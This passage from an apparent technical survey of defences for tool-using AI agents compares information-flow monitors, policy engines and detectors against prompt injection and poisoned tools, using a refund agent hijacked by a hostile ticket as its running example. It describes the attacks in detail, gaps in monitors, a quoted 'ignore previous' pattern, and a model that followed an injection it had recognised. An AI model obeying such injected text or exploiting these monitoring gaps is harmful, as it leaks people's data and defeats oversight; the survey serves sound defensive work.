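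A plan written from the user's request can't include steps that the agent learns about only from a web page, so a large loss on AgentDyn is plausible. But a score of exactly zero for every model may also be due to the adaptation, so it is weak evidence about the original CaMeL. Zhang and colleagues report no timings or token counts for any of the systems they tested.

### A monitor outside the agent

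Palumbo and colleagues leave the agent's planning unchanged and put a monitor, called FORGE, around its actions. FORGE keeps a graph of every message, tool call and result, with a link wherever one of them may have influenced another. It links each message from the model to everything in the history that the model received. Before a call runs, FORGE applies rules in Datalog, a logic language from database research. Adapted to the shop, their rule against private data flowing to outside destinations would be:

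```
untrusted(X) :- ticket_text(X).
untrusted(X) :- depends_on(X, Y), untrusted(Y).

private(X) :- customer_record(X).
private(X) :- depends_on(X, Y), private(Y).

deny(Call) :- email_to_outsider(Call), untrusted(Call), private(Call).
```

The symbol `:-` means "if", and a comma means "and". The second and fourth rules carry labels along a chain of links of any length. In the attack from the ticket, the email depends on a message from the model, which depends on both the ticket and the customer records. The email is therefore untrusted and private, and FORGE blocks it. But like Schneider's rule about reading and sending, it would also block every refund confirmation.

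Palumbo and colleagues tested a rule of this kind with GPT-4.1-mini on documents that it had to summarise and email. One document contained instructions to send secret merger plans to an outsider. The agent sent the plans in all five trials when only a prompt forbade leaks, but never did so with FORGE. It also completed a harmless task all five times with FORGE. That task was emailing an internal report to a colleague, which involved no untrusted text or outside recipient, so it didn't test whether the rule blocks useful work. Average time per scenario rose from 5.3 seconds to between 7.6 and 11.1 seconds, depending on the policy.

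Rules on the graph can also require an earlier event. In a system of five agents that study drug side effects, a rule allowed an agent to query US drug labels only after a supervisor's approval in the same session. The rule reduced the number of unauthorized queries in 15 trials from 40 to zero. All 15 answers were correct with or without it, but the average time rose from 59.4 to 67.3 seconds and the cost from 5.9 to 7.1 cents. Much of the added time came from the agents having to obtain approval and try again after a refusal. In separate measurements on the airline benchmark, the monitor took less than a millisecond per decision.

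### How much work the labels block

AgentDojo gives a better test of the objection, because many of its ordinary tasks require the agent to act on outside text. Palumbo and colleagues used FORGE to compare two policies on it, with GPT-4o as the agent. The first, taken from FIDES, forbids any consequential call once untrusted content is in the agent's context. It also forbids any disclosure of private data to a destination without clearance. The second, which Palumbo and colleagues wrote, checks where a call's individual arguments came from.

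The experiment covered 97 ordinary tasks and 949 attacks, each run five times. In every row below, the agent program also repeated the user's request after each batch of tool results, which is itself a simple defence. With the tool filter, a model chooses which tools to permit based on the user's request. The attack figures leave out attempts that FORGE blocked completely.

| Defence | Ordinary tasks completed | User's task completed during attacks | Attack success | Average time |
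|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated request only | 83.7% | 72.5% | 14.1% | 5.9 s |
| Tool filter | 73.4% | 69.5% | 3.1% | 6.4 s |
| FIDES policy | 33.2% | 34.4% | 0.3% | 10.2 s |
| Policy on arguments | 62.5% | 63.8% | 0.2% | 7.7 s |

The objection holds for labels that cover the agent's whole context, because the FIDES policy prevented the agent from finishing half of all tasks. FORGE refused at least one call in 287 of the 485 ordinary runs under this policy, and the agent recovered and finished the task in only 10 of those. However, the experiment used AgentDojo's own agent instead of FIDES's planner, so it apparently left out FIDES's own remedy, which is to hide tool results. The full FIDES system may complete more tasks.

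Checking individual arguments recovered 29 of the 50 points lost. Under this policy, the agent may write to an address that appears in the user's request or in the operator's records, even after it has read hostile text. The user must also have asked for that kind of action, such as a deletion. If the user asks the agent to delete the largest file, the monitor works out from the listing which file that is and compares it with the agent's choice. Checking where the file name came from wouldn't be enough, because all the names come from the same listing. FORGE refused calls in 151 of the 485 ordinary runs, and the agent recovered in 36 of those 151.

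Some of this gain comes from protecting private data less strictly. The rule on destinations would still allow the email that sends Ben's address to Anna. To block that email, the shop would have to combine the rule with the tags described above, and it would again have to work out which data the model used.

The tool filter is much simpler than either policy and completed more tasks, so on these figures an operator who can accept a 3% attack success rate might prefer it. It would not help against the attack in the ticket, which uses only tools the refund agent needs.

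Under the policy on arguments, ten of the 4,745 attacks still succeeded. In all ten, the agent recommended the attacker's hotel in its final answer, which involves no tool call for a monitor to check. Average time rose by 30%, but the median rose by only about 6%, so a minority of runs probably caused most of the delay.

### Asking a model where an argument came from

Comparing an argument with the user's request works only if the user supplied it. If an agent finds the right recipient on a web page, someone has to judge whether that recipient belongs to the task. ActGov has a language model make this judgement but leaves the decision on the call to fixed rules:

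1. The agent proposes a call, and ActGov holds it.
2. Ordinary code establishes the facts that it can compute, such as whether the tool sends data out and whether the agent has already read something sensitive.
3. A model answers a few narrower questions by choosing from fixed lists. For an argument's origin, the options include the user's request, the context of the task, injected content and "unknown".
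4. The rules take these facts and allow the call, refuse it or refer it to a person.

For the outsider's address in the ticket, the model should choose "injected content", and a rule then refuses the email.

Zhang and colleagues had GPT-5.5 draft and revise the rules over ten rounds, using half of each benchmark's attacks, and people reviewed the drafts. The researchers then tested the resulting rules on the other half. The figures here are for DeepSeek-v4-pro as the agent.

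| Defence | AgentDojo: tasks completed | AgentDojo: attack success | AgentDyn: tasks completed | AgentDyn: attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.8% | 6.1% | 76.7% | 8.6% |
| ActGov | 75.5% | 0% | 60.0% | 0.7% |
| Progent | 81.6% | 0.8% | 21.7% | 1.4% |
| CaMeL, adapted | 20.4% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| ActGov with the other benchmark's rules | 22.4% | 0% | 10.0% | 0% |

The last row matters most for an operator with new tools. ActGov's rules remained safe on the benchmark they were not made for, but they blocked nearly all useful work there. Some of the rules are very specific. For example, one AgentDyn rule forbids the agent from checking a bank balance before paying a bill, unless the task requires that check.

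ActGov's 60.0% completion rate on AgentDyn may also be too favourable. Zhang and colleagues split the attacks in half, but their completion rates for ordinary tasks are all multiples of one sixtieth. This suggests that they tested on all 60 user tasks, including some that had helped to shape the rules. The other defences had no such preparation. When Zhang and colleagues left out the human review and used only five rounds and half of the training data, completion fell to 53.3% with DeepSeek-v4-pro as the drafter. With two other models as drafters, it was 28% and 32%.

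As in the Progent tests, nobody designed the attacks to get around this defence. If a ticket presents the outsider's address as the customer's and the model chooses "context of the task", the fixed rules may allow the email.

### One policy in three forms

Once a system has reduced a call to a list of facts, a model could also make the decision. *ToolGuardian* (Ravindran and Deochake, 2026) compares this with two alternatives. Ravindran and Deochake implemented one policy as instructions to the language model gpt-oss-120b, as Python code with risk scores and hand-written checks, and as a logic program that reaches a decision through explicit rules. All three versions received the same facts.

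The first experiment used the policy to decide which tools an agent should have. The test set contained eight harmless tools and eight malicious copies that performed the same functions. Using evidence from the tools' descriptions, system calls and observed effects, all three versions classified 14 of the 16 correctly. Adding an analysis of the source code exposed more malicious tools but also made powerful harmless ones look dangerous.

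| Version, with source analysis | Malicious tools rejected | Harmless tools rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Python code | 8 of 8 | 5 of 8 |
| Language model | 7 of 8 | 2 of 8 |
| Logic program | 7 of 8 | 2 of 8 |

Even the harmless tools that passed came with restrictions on their use, in all three versions.

Ravindran and Deochake then tested 20 workflows, some of which combined harmless steps in a harmful way. In one, an agent reads records from a database and then updates a project on GitHub, an outside service. The policy allows either step alone but not the two in that order. All three versions classified all 20 workflows correctly.

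Ravindran and Deochake point out that they designed the workflows together with the rules. Their reported scores also imply that only six of the 20 workflows were harmless. A checker that wrongly blocks 30% of harmless workflows would still pass all six about 12% of the time, so the perfect score is weak evidence that the checker rarely blocks harmless workflows.

When its rules on combinations were removed, the Python version allowed four harmful workflows, though it still judged all the single-step workflows correctly. With a shorter prompt that left out the explicit rules, the language model blocked four of the six harmless workflows and allowed one harmful one. Both versions had the same facts as before, so the written policy accounted for the difference.

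The full prompt used about 3,300 tokens per decision. Checking all four calls in a refund this way would use about 13,000 tokens per ticket. The logic program used no tokens and ran in negligible time, but people had to write its rules and exceptions.

### Tools that break the labels

CaMeL and FIDES label a tool's reply mainly by which tool produced it and what went into the current call. These labels are correct only if the reply depends on nothing else. Aun and colleagues studied tools that violate this assumption because their publisher hid malicious code in them. Each tool had a valid digital signature, but a signature only proves who published the code.

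In one experiment, a tool reads scanned documents through an outside text-recognition service. The agent gives the tool a salary sheet in one call and an invoice in a later one. The service is cleared to receive only the invoice, but the tool has kept the salary sheet in memory and adds it to the invoice request. A firewall allows the request because the service is on its list, and the label on the reply mentions only the invoice. MCPGuard-Dynamic, a defence from Meta that limits the files and destinations a tool may use, did not stop this leak in any trial, though it blocked direct uploads to unlisted hosts.

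Aun and colleagues' own defence, germline execution, controls which data the tool's code can reach:

1. A clean process loads the tool but never receives user data.
2. For each call, the system groups the possible recipients of data by what they may see, and makes one copy of the process for each group.
3. Each copy receives only the data that its group may see. The copy that contacts the text-recognition service has the invoice, while the copy that answers the agent also has the salary sheet but can't send requests to the service.
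4. After the call, the system discards the copies.

They tested 51 attack cases three times each. The second, third and fourth rows each add a protection to the row above.

| Protection | Runs with a leak, out of 153 |
|---|---|
| Signature check | 114 |
| Labels on tool replies | 108 |
| Limits on files and destinations | 51 |
| A new process for each call | 15 |
| Germline execution | 0 |

Labels alone prevented almost none of these leaks. Starting a new process for each call erases a tool's memory of earlier calls, but the tool can still mix data it receives within one call. Aun and colleagues wrote both the attacks and the defence, and they counted a leak only when they recognised planted markers in what the tool sent out. The result of zero leaks therefore applies only to these attacks and to the encodings they looked for.

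They also tested CaMeL's interpreter with a tool that stores data from earlier calls. In its second reply, the tool repeated a private email from the first. CaMeL labelled this reply as public and allowed the agent to send it to an untrusted recipient, although it blocked the agent from sending the same email directly. The attack works only if the operator has marked the tool as having no side effects, which CaMeL doesn't check.

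A call that needed one copy took 10 to 49 milliseconds, and a call that needed three took about 97. In an ordinary session, 31 of 33 calls needed only one copy. When a language model chose the calls, the agent completed all seven test tasks. A typical run took 2.04 seconds, compared with 1.81 to 1.97 seconds under the other defences.

Spreading labels are again a problem for tools that run on someone else's server, because the operator can't copy those tools. Germline execution has to treat such a tool as one that may repeat anything it was ever allowed to receive. When the remote tool was honest, germline execution blocked three public posts, while ordinary labels blocked one.

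### What the proofs cover

Aun and colleagues prove the strongest property of any of these systems. For every tool, however malicious, the requests that reach a destination d in call k satisfy

Delivered(d) = F(m, X_d, σ_d, τ, R_d)

where m is public information about the call, X_d the data that d may see, σ_d the stored state that d may see, τ a fixed clock and random seed, and R_d the replies that the copy may receive. Nothing else appears in the formula, so changing the salary sheet can't change what the text-recognition service receives. Schneider showed that a monitor of a single run can't enforce such a property exactly. Germline execution gets around this limit because it controls each copy's inputs instead of judging the tool's behaviour.

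The proof assumes that the copies are isolated, the original process holds no user data, and the labels are correct. It treats a call's ordinary arguments as public, so it does not protect a customer's address if the agent types it into an argument instead of passing it as a labelled item. It also leaves out timing, a covert channel in Lampson's terms. Aun and colleagues measured a leak of 38 to 48 bits per second between copies that ran at the same time, and at most 0.61 bits per second between copies that ran one after another.

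FORGE makes a simpler guarantee that a call won't run if the rules deny it. This holds if every relevant call passes through the monitor and the graph is accurate. A missing link in the graph can hide a leak, while an unnecessary one only blocks more work. Code that opens its own network connection, outside the software libraries FORGE monitors, bypasses FORGE.

In ActGov, a solver checks the rules in advance, much as Cedar's analysis does. It searches for a combination of facts r and a decision v such that

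Domain(r) ∧ P(r, v) ∧ ¬A(r, v)

which means that r is a possible combination, the policy P gives the decision v, and this violates a safety requirement A. If no such combination exists, the rules can't violate the requirement. The proof covers the rules but not the model that supplies the facts, so it still holds when that model mistakes an attacker's address for one that belongs to the task.

The policy itself can still be wrong. Palumbo and colleagues had a model translate an airline's written policy into Datalog five times, and revised each version until it matched a second judgement from the same model on every recorded decision. In new runs, the five versions completed between 67% and 100% of tasks. The worst version blocked a legitimate cancellation in all five attempts. The recordings it came from contained only forbidden cancellations, so a rule that refused every cancellation would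 have matched the judgement on each one.

People assign the labels and can easily get them wrong. The shop might label its customer database as trusted because its own staff maintain it. But if customers can fill in a field for delivery instructions, an attacker can put hidden instructions there, and `lookup_customer` will return them with a trusted label. To prevent this, the shop would have to label each field separately and update the labels whenever someone adds one.

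## Experiments with detectors of suspicious tool calls

A wrong label, like the one on the delivery-instructions field, defeats every rule that relies on it. A detector estimates how likely a text, a call or a whole run is to be hostile without needing the label, so it can catch an attack that no rule anticipated.

Detectors of suspicious tool calls belong to four families.

| Family | What it examines | What it learns from | How it decides |
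|---|---|---|---|
| Description checks | The text a tool server supplies about its tools | Hand-written patterns, or the version someone approved | A pattern matches, or the text has changed |
| Layered classifiers | One piece of text at a time | Labelled examples of attacks and harmless text | Cheap tests first, slower ones for what remains |
| Sequence models | The order and content of many calls | Logs of harmless runs, sometimes with labelled attacks | The run is too far from normal |
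| Reviewer models | A proposed call, with the task and the history | A language model's general training and a written instruction | The model answers allow, refuse or ask |

### Poisoned tool descriptions

The refund agent's model reads the descriptions of its tools before the agent opens its first ticket. These descriptions come from outside. Whoever publishes a tool server writes them and can include instructions to the model. Security researchers call this tool poisoning.

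Shaikh and Montaruli (2026) measured how often tool-poisoning attacks work and examined whether agent frameworks, the software libraries developers use to build agents, do anything to stop them. They reported the results in *MCP Tool Poisoning in Agentic AI Frameworks*, a paper for a security workshop in November 2026. They combined 12 configurations (eleven frameworks, plus OpenAI's API used directly) with 18 models and 45 attack scenarios. In each run, the agent had a harmless tool server, a malicious one and a folder with a planted secret. A separate server recorded any request to the attacker's address.

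The attack succeeded in 22.9% of the runs that produced a verdict, where success means that the agent made a call that served the attacker. The secret reached the attacker's server in only 12% of the successful runs, partly because many of the attacker's tools were dummies that sent nothing.

None of the 12 configurations deliberately checks a description before passing it to the model. Nine of them had attack success rates between 23.4% and 26.1%, and the other three differed because of unrelated design choices. Pydantic AI refuses to register two tools with the same name, which blocked 14 of the scenarios and lowered its rate to 16.6%. AG2 rarely completes the outgoing request that an attack needs, so its rate was 4.6%. Smolagents, which presents tools to the model as code, had the highest rate, 34.4%.

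The choice of model mattered far more. Attacks succeeded in 0.4% of runs with Claude Fable 5 and 49.7% with Amazon Nova Pro, the lowest and highest rates. The Fable figure excludes runs blocked by the provider's content filter, and would be 13.5% if all of those counted as successful attacks.

Shaikh and Montaruli sent five reports to four organizations, which rejected all of them. LangChain's maintainers replied that their library is meant to pass descriptions on unchanged. Microsoft replied that an attacker would already have to control a tool server, and that its documentation describes tool servers as trusted. The maintainers of an MCP development kit said that the host program's review of tool calls provides the protection. Each answer is defensible, but together they leave the check to the operator, who may assume that the framework does it.

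To test a simple check, the researchers wrote a scanner that searches tool descriptions for encoded text, wording that resembles an instruction, and lengths over 500 characters. It flagged 20 of the 45 scenarios, along with 9 of 125 harmless descriptions from ten public servers (a false alarm rate of 7.2%). The check for instruction-like wording accounted for all 20 detections. Six of the nine false alarms were descriptions that legitimately told the model to use a different tool for some purpose. Some of the missed scenarios deliver their instructions in a tool's results, which the scanner doesn't read.

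A fingerprint answers a narrower question, whether a description has changed since someone approved it:

1. When a person approves a tool, the agent program or gateway computes a hash of its description and argument list. A hash is a short code that changes if even one character of the text changes.
2. Each time the server sends its list of tools, the program computes the hash again and compares it with the stored one.
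3. If the two differ, the program withholds the tool until someone has read the new version.

Comparing a tool description's fingerprint with that of the approved version catches every change to the text and takes almost no time. It flags legitimate updates too, but a reviewer only has to read what changed. It can't show that the approved version was honest, and it doesn't cover a server whose code changes while its description stays the same. Rostamzadeh, Narula and colleagues (2026), in *MCP-DPT*, use that case, known as a rug pull, to explain why tools need to be checked while they run as well as before approval. Shaikh and Montaruli recommend fingerprints but tested only the scanner.

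Neither check would notice the attack in the ticket, because the ticket reaches the model as a tool's result.

### The three stages of MCP-Guard

Xing, Qi and colleagues (2025), in *MCP-Guard*, built a proxy that inspects the text passing between an agent and its tool servers. It runs the cheapest tests first:

1. Small pattern detectors search for known signs of an attack, such as database commands, paths to sensitive files or servers missing from an approved list. A high-risk match ends the inspection, and the proxy rejects the text.
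2. A trained classifier estimates the probability that the text is malicious. It is an embedding model, which turns text into a list of numbers that reflects its meaning. Training on labelled attacks and harmless tool descriptions raised its accuracy from 65% to 96%.
3. A general language model reads the text and answers "safe", "unsafe" or "unsure". If it is unsure, the probability from the trained classifier decides, with a threshold of, for example, 0.45.

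The test set contained 621 harmless tool descriptions and about 430 attacks. Xing and colleagues report precision, the share of flagged items that are attacks, and the false alarm rates below are calculated from it. For comparison, they also ran MCP-Scan, a scanner from Invariant Labs.

| Configuration | Attacks caught | False alarm rate | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patterns only | 38.9% | 0.6% | 2 ms |
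| Patterns and classifier | 94.0% | 2.7% | 49 ms |
| All three stages, with GPT-4o-mini | 99.5% | 6.4% | 506 ms |
| All three stages, with Llama3:8B | 98.8% | 5.8% | 91 ms |
| MCP-Scan | 85.6% | 0.2% | 613 ms |

The language model was partly meant to reduce false alarms, but using GPT-4o-mini more than doubled them, from 17 to 40. It also helped the proxy catch 24 more attacks. That trade-off is good in a test where 40% of the items are attacks, but poor if only one call in 10,000 is hostile, as in the earlier example. An operator with little staff time might prefer MCP-Scan, which missed one attack in seven but flagged only one harmless description.

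Detection rates in a new deployment will probably be lower than these. The training and test data came from one collection, so the classifier was tested on the same types of attacks it was trained on. Xing and colleagues also revised the keywords for the pattern detectors after an early version rejected too many harmless items.

The false alarm rates are just as hard to apply to the shop, because all the harmless items were tool descriptions, not messages from customers telling the shop what to do. One of the published patterns is "ignore previous", so a customer who writes "please ignore previous email, I found the receipt" might trigger it. Before letting such a proxy reject tickets, the shop should run it on a few thousand old ones and count how many it flags.

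### Models of normal call sequences

The refund agent makes the same four calls in the same order for most tickets. A sequence model learns such patterns from logs and flags runs that depart from them.

*TraceAegis* (Liu, Ruan and colleagues, 2025) learns what normal runs look like from the records of a tool gateway, so it needs no access to the agent's prompts or reasoning. It works out which tools normally come before others, splits past runs into short recurring units, and derives conditions on the content of those units. It then checks the order of each new run and then its meaning. In the paper's example, an agent that directs patients to hospital departments fails the order check if it calls a department's tool before looking up the symptoms. If it sends a patient with foot pain to the ear, nose and throat department, it passes the order check but fails the meaning check.

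TraceAegis achieved reported F1 scores of 0.93 in a healthcare scenario and 0.96 in a procurement scenario, each with 1,300 harmless and 300 abnormal behaviours. The F1 score is the harmonic mean of precision and the detection rate. If both were 0.93, the system would miss 7% of abnormal runs, and 7% of its alerts would be false. Nearly one run in five in these tests is abnormal, a higher share than in most real traffic. TraceAegis also detected attacks by a technology company's own red team, a group that attacks systems to test them.

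New logs can add to the sequences of tool calls that TraceAegis treats as normal but can't remove any. If an attack gets into the logs during the learning period, TraceAegis will treat its sequence as normal until someone rebuilds the model from clean data.

Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Skynet*, measure how far a run lies from past harmless ones. They represent the run as a graph G of its steps and the dependencies between them. A neural network converts the graph into a point z(G), placed so that similar runs lie close together. Because harmless work comes in several kinds, they summarise it with several centres c₁ to c_K. In the shop, one centre might stand for refunds and another for changes of address. The run's score is its squared distance from the nearest centre:

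S(G) = min_k ‖z(G) − c_k‖²

Skynet flags the run if the score exceeds a threshold. The operator sets this threshold so that only a chosen share of the harmless training runs, such as 1%, would exceed it. On three public benchmarks of attacks and failures, Zhang and colleagues report high detection rates, a false alarm rate below 1%, and delays short enough for live monitoring.

That false alarm rate is the most encouraging in this family, but it depends on future work resembling the training runs. If the shop starts selling furniture and its agent has to arrange pickups, harmless runs will move away from every centre. The harmless training runs also came from a different dataset than the benchmarks, so part of the measured distance may reflect differences between the datasets rather than attacks.

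*Trajectory Guard* (Advani, 2026) describes a network trained to compress an agent's plan and reconstruct it. The network should reconstruct unfamiliar plans badly, so a poor reconstruction is a warning sign. It also learns whether a plan suits its task. A check takes 32 milliseconds, 17 to 27 times faster than the language models tested for comparison. The F1 scores were 0.88 to 0.94 on test sets in which half the plans were faulty. If precision and detection rate were equal, the detector wrongly flagged between 6% and 12% of the good plans, which is far too many for automatic blocking.

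### What the call sequence leaves out

The order of calls often isn't enough to identify a suspicious one. For example, an email that sends Ben's address to Anna comes at the same point in the run as a proper confirmation. In *Content-Aware Attack Detection in LLM Agent Tool-Call Traffic*, Zavrak (2026) compared detectors that had only metadata, such as tool names and the length of replies, with detectors that also had the text of arguments and replies, to measure how much the content helps detection.

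The main data set contained 605 harmless and 3,797 attacked sessions from 80 tasks. Zavrak scored the detectors by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen attacked session gets a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless one, which is 0.5 for guessing. Detectors that used only metadata scored about 0.64, and adding the content raised this to at least 0.89. The best result, 0.975, came from a fairly simple method (decision trees on averaged text embeddings) that ignored the order of the calls. A network monitor that can't decrypt traffic therefore has little chance of detecting these attacks, however good its model is.

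Zavrak's other finding casts doubt on many published scores. The metadata detector scored 0.898 when he divided the sessions at random, which put the same tasks in both training and test data, but 0.640 when he kept the tasks separate. Most of its apparent performance came from this overlap. With content included, the difference was smaller, 0.992 against 0.891.

Even the stricter figures may be too high. The harmless sessions came from eight language models, while all the attacks targeted one, so a detector could raise its score by recognising that model's typical behaviour. An AUROC also doesn't give the false alarm rate at the threshold an operator would use. Zavrak mentions another detector, trained on 35,000 synthetic runs, that flagged 66.7% of harmless data.

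His detector needs the complete session, so it can help an investigation but can't stop an email. A detector that works during the run has to decide from partial evidence. *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures* (2026) uses CUSUM, a standard method for noticing a change in a stream of measurements. It was designed for agents that go wrong by themselves, but the calculation would work for attacks too. At each step t, the monitor measures how surprising the step is, x_t, subtracts an allowance k, and keeps a running total:

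C_t = max(0, C_{t−1} + x_t − k)

The detector raises an alarm when C_t exceeds a limit h. Suppose the shop gives ordinary steps a surprise of 0 and each lookup of a customer not on the ticket a surprise of 1, with k = 0.5 and h = 2. A single extra lookup for a returned gift raises the total to 0.5, and the next ordinary step brings it back to 0. In the ticket attack, each lookup adds 0.5, so the total passes the limit at the fifth lookup. The alarm comes after the agent has read five records, long before it has collected 500.

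### Reviewer models

A reviewer model can use information that the other families mostly lack, such as what the user asked for. The agent program or gateway holds the proposed call and gives the reviewer the task, the relevant history and the call. The reviewer returns "allow", "refuse" or "ask", and ordinary code enforces that decision.

The code that enforces a detector's answer is essential, because a model may recognise an attack and still go along with it. In the tests of poisoned descriptions, Claude Sonnet 5 made the attacker's call in ten runs. Shaikh and Montaruli found that in four of these it had first identified the text as a prompt injection. If a separate reviewer had given the same warning, the gateway could have refused the call.

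Xing and colleagues tested eight models as judges without the other two stages of MCP-Guard. Each model judged one text at a time, without the task or history, so the results show how much the judges differ but not how well a reviewer with full context would perform.

| Model | Attacks caught | False alarm rate | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 97.0% | 5.8% | 0.79 s |
| Deepseek-chat | 92.8% | 8.1% | 3.36 s |
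| Gemma:7B | 90.7% | 95.5% | 0.41 s |
| Qwen2.5:0.5B | 85.2% | 25.3% | 0.16 s |
| Llama2:13B | 73.6% | 77.3% | 1.49 s |
| Mistral:7B | 67.4% | 6.4% | 0.44 s |
| Llama3:8B | 41.0% | 0.6% | 0.17 s |
| Tinyllama:1.1B | 13.7% | 6.4% | 0.63 s |

Gemma flagged nearly everything, which explains its respectable detection rate. Most of these models are small and all are old by 2026 standards, so a current model would probably do better. Even the best wrongly flagged one harmless text in 17. Each refund takes four tool calls, so if that model had the same error rate on tool calls and its errors were independent, it would interrupt about a fifth of refunds.

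Training a model specifically to review agent runs can help. *TrajAD* (2026) describes a model trained to check an agent's run at intervals and find the step where it went wrong. It did better than general-purpose models, which struggled with this task. To train such a model, the operator needs labelled examples of bad runs, which a general-purpose reviewer does not require.

Some commercial products already include reviewers for tool calls. OpenAI's coding agent Codex has auto-review, and Anthropic's Claude Code has automatic approval. The security product Microsoft Defender checks the tool calls of agents built in Microsoft's Copilot Studio.

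For any such reviewer, the operator has to know what the program does when no answer arrives in time. If it allows the call, the agent keeps working during a reviewer outage but without the reviewer's protection, and if it refuses, the outage stops every refund. With a one-second limit, a judge as slow as Deepseek-chat, which averaged 3.36 seconds, would routinely miss the deadline. GPT-4o-mini would usually meet it, but its average of 0.79 seconds leaves little room for slow responses, and Xing and colleagues warn that network delays could add to these times.

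The shop can choose separately for each of its four tools whether a call must wait for a verdict. It could let `read_ticket` proceed without one and hold `send_email` until the verdict arrives, because a late confirmation does little harm and nobody can recall a sent email.

Each check by a reviewer takes another model call, which is also a reason to use reviewers selectively. *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures* therefore runs a lightweight statistical alarm on every step and calls a model judge only when a case needs escalation. The judge then can't correct an attack that the alarm misses. Fixed triggers for review, such as any email to a new address, would reduce that risk.

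### Threats that existing tools leave unwatched

Even an accurate detector covers only the part of the system it was built for. *MCP-38* (Shen, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) lists 38 threats to systems that use MCP and compares them with the coverage of five security tools (three scanners and two proxies). The paper states that the tools together cover at most 18 of the threats, but its table names only 10.

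None of the five covers indirect prompt injection, the attack in the ticket. They also leave out an agent's gradual drift from its goal, the spread of hostile text between agents through shared context, and agent activity that leaves no record. Unrecorded activity undermines every detector that learns from logs. MCP does not provide an audit trail by default, so an operator without a logging gateway has nothing to train a sequence model on.

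Rostamzadeh and colleagues compared 49 attacks with 13 defences. They judged whether each defence is positioned to stop an attack, but did not test whether it does. The defences concentrate on tools, scanning their descriptions and monitoring their execution. They provide little protection in the host program, which turns the model's decisions into actions, and almost none in the network connections between the parts. The paper is inconsistent about the supply chain, which has some of the best coverage in its figures but appears among the neglected areas in its conclusion.

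The two analyses also disagree about prompt injection. Rostamzadeh and colleagues list MCP-Scan among the eight of 13 defences that cover it, but Shen and colleagues do not credit MCP-Scan with this coverage. Much of the disagreement comes from how prompt injection is defined. A scanner that finds instructions in a tool's description covers one form of prompt injection, but it never reads the customer's message. Rostamzadeh and colleagues separately list goal hijacking, in which the attacker changes what the agent treats as its task, and none of the 13 defences covers it. A vendor's claim to "cover prompt injection" is therefore unclear unless it specifies which texts the product reads.

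Both groups consider only security products for MCP. Network segments and the rules on data described earlier would fill some of the gaps, particularly those in the connections and the host program.

### What a sound test needs

Detectors tested on fixed attacks do worse when attackers adapt, and Shaikh and Montaruli cite an experiment in which adaptive attacks on agents succeeded 2.13 times as often as static ones. None of the detection rates above comes from a test in which the attacker could study the detector and try again. A test that an operator could rely on would have these features:

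- The test tasks and attacks don't appear in the training data, and the threshold is fixed before the test starts.
- Harmless and attacked runs use the same agent, model and kinds of task, so that only the attack distinguishes them.
- Independent testers know how the detector works and may revise their attacks, and the results state how many attempts they had.
- The harmless runs come from real work and there are enough of them to measure a low false alarm rate.
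- The report gives the detection rate at the chosen threshold, the delay for the slowest calls, and task completion with the detector switched on.

It is easy to underestimate how many harmless calls are needed to show that a detector rarely raises false alarms. If it raises none in n harmless calls, the 95% upper confidence bound on its false-alarm rate is about 3/n. Showing that the rate is below 1 in 10,000 therefore takes about 30,000 harmless calls with no false alarms. Even zero false alarms on the 621 harmless items in the MCP-Guard test would have shown only that the rate is below about 0.5%. Most operators have more harmless traffic in a week than researchers have in their test sets, so they can measure the false-alarm rate themselves.

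### Responses to an alert about the refund agent

In the ticket attack, different signs become available at different moments.

| Moment | What a detector could notice | Suitable family |
|---|---|---|
| The ticket arrives | Instructions to an agent inside a customer's message | A classifier that reads tool results |
| Second lookup | A customer with no connection to the ticket | A reviewer model |
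| Fifth lookup | More lookups than any refund needs | A sequence model |
| `send_email` | Many people's records, going to an address the customer has never used | A reviewer model, or a classifier that reads arguments |

The early signs are weaker evidence. A strange sentence in a ticket may be a joke or a quotation from a news story, and a second lookup may concern a gift. The evidence is strong by the time the email is ready, but the agent has then read hundreds of records, and only the sending of the email can still be stopped. The response should therefore depend on how likely the alert is to be correct and on what the next call can do.

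| Response | Effect on the attack | Cost of a false alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Log | The records leave, but the shop can find out whose they were | Almost none |
| Ask | The email waits for a clerk | A few minutes of staff time and a delayed reply |
| Block | This email doesn't go out, though the agent may try something else | A customer gets no confirmation |
| Suspend the agent | All further calls stop | Unfinished work, such as a refund without an email |

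Logging is a suitable response to the second lookup, because blocking it would stop every gift return. Asking the clerk for approval works for an email to an unfamiliar address, provided the clerk reads the request and doesn't approve it out of habit. Blocking works best when the agent can recover, for example by sending a plain confirmation to the address on file. But an agent that is still following the ticket's instructions may look for another way to send the records, so the detector should treat the rest of the run as more suspicious after a blocked email.

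Suspension deals with that problem, and Shen and colleagues recommend it for sessions that exceed their call budget. The shop could set the budget at five lookups per ticket, which allows for the extra lookups that gifts and duplicate accounts require. Suspending only the session for the suspicious ticket stops the attack as well as suspending the whole refund service would, and other customers still get their refunds. If one alert stopped the whole service, anyone could halt it by writing a suspicious ticket.

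## What deployed systems and surveys show about the costs

Asking a clerk about a suspicious email protects the shop only if the clerk reads the request. The best field data on whether people read such requests comes from companies that make coding agents, because these agents ask for permission so often. The companies collected most of the figures themselves, about products they sell.

### How often people approve

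*Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, April 2026) gives OpenAI's own figures for its coding agent, Codex. Of 10,000 actions inside the company, 9,280 stayed within the agent's sandbox and needed no approval. The other 720 would each have interrupted a user who approved requests manually. At that rate, a task of 50 actions would raise three or four requests. OpenAI calls the snapshot illustrative, and the ratio depends on the sandbox's settings.

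Some users face far more requests. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026), an analysis of 290 reports about agents and users' files, describes people who turned off all prompts to avoid answering hundreds per session. Automatic approval was a factor in 80 of the reports. In 31, the prompt gave the user too little information to judge the request. For example, a request to run `python3 setup.py` looks routine, but approving it runs whatever code the script contains. These reports don't show how often approval goes wrong.

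In March 2026, Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported that users accepted 93% of Claude Code's permission prompts. By August the figure was 97%, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Both figures are self-reported.

A rate this high doesn't prove that people approve without reading, because a careful reader would also approve nearly all requests if nearly all were harmless. OpenAI's reviewer model approved 713 of the 720 requests in the snapshot. Anthropic points out that users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code proposes, but people can reject a plan for reasons unrelated to safety.

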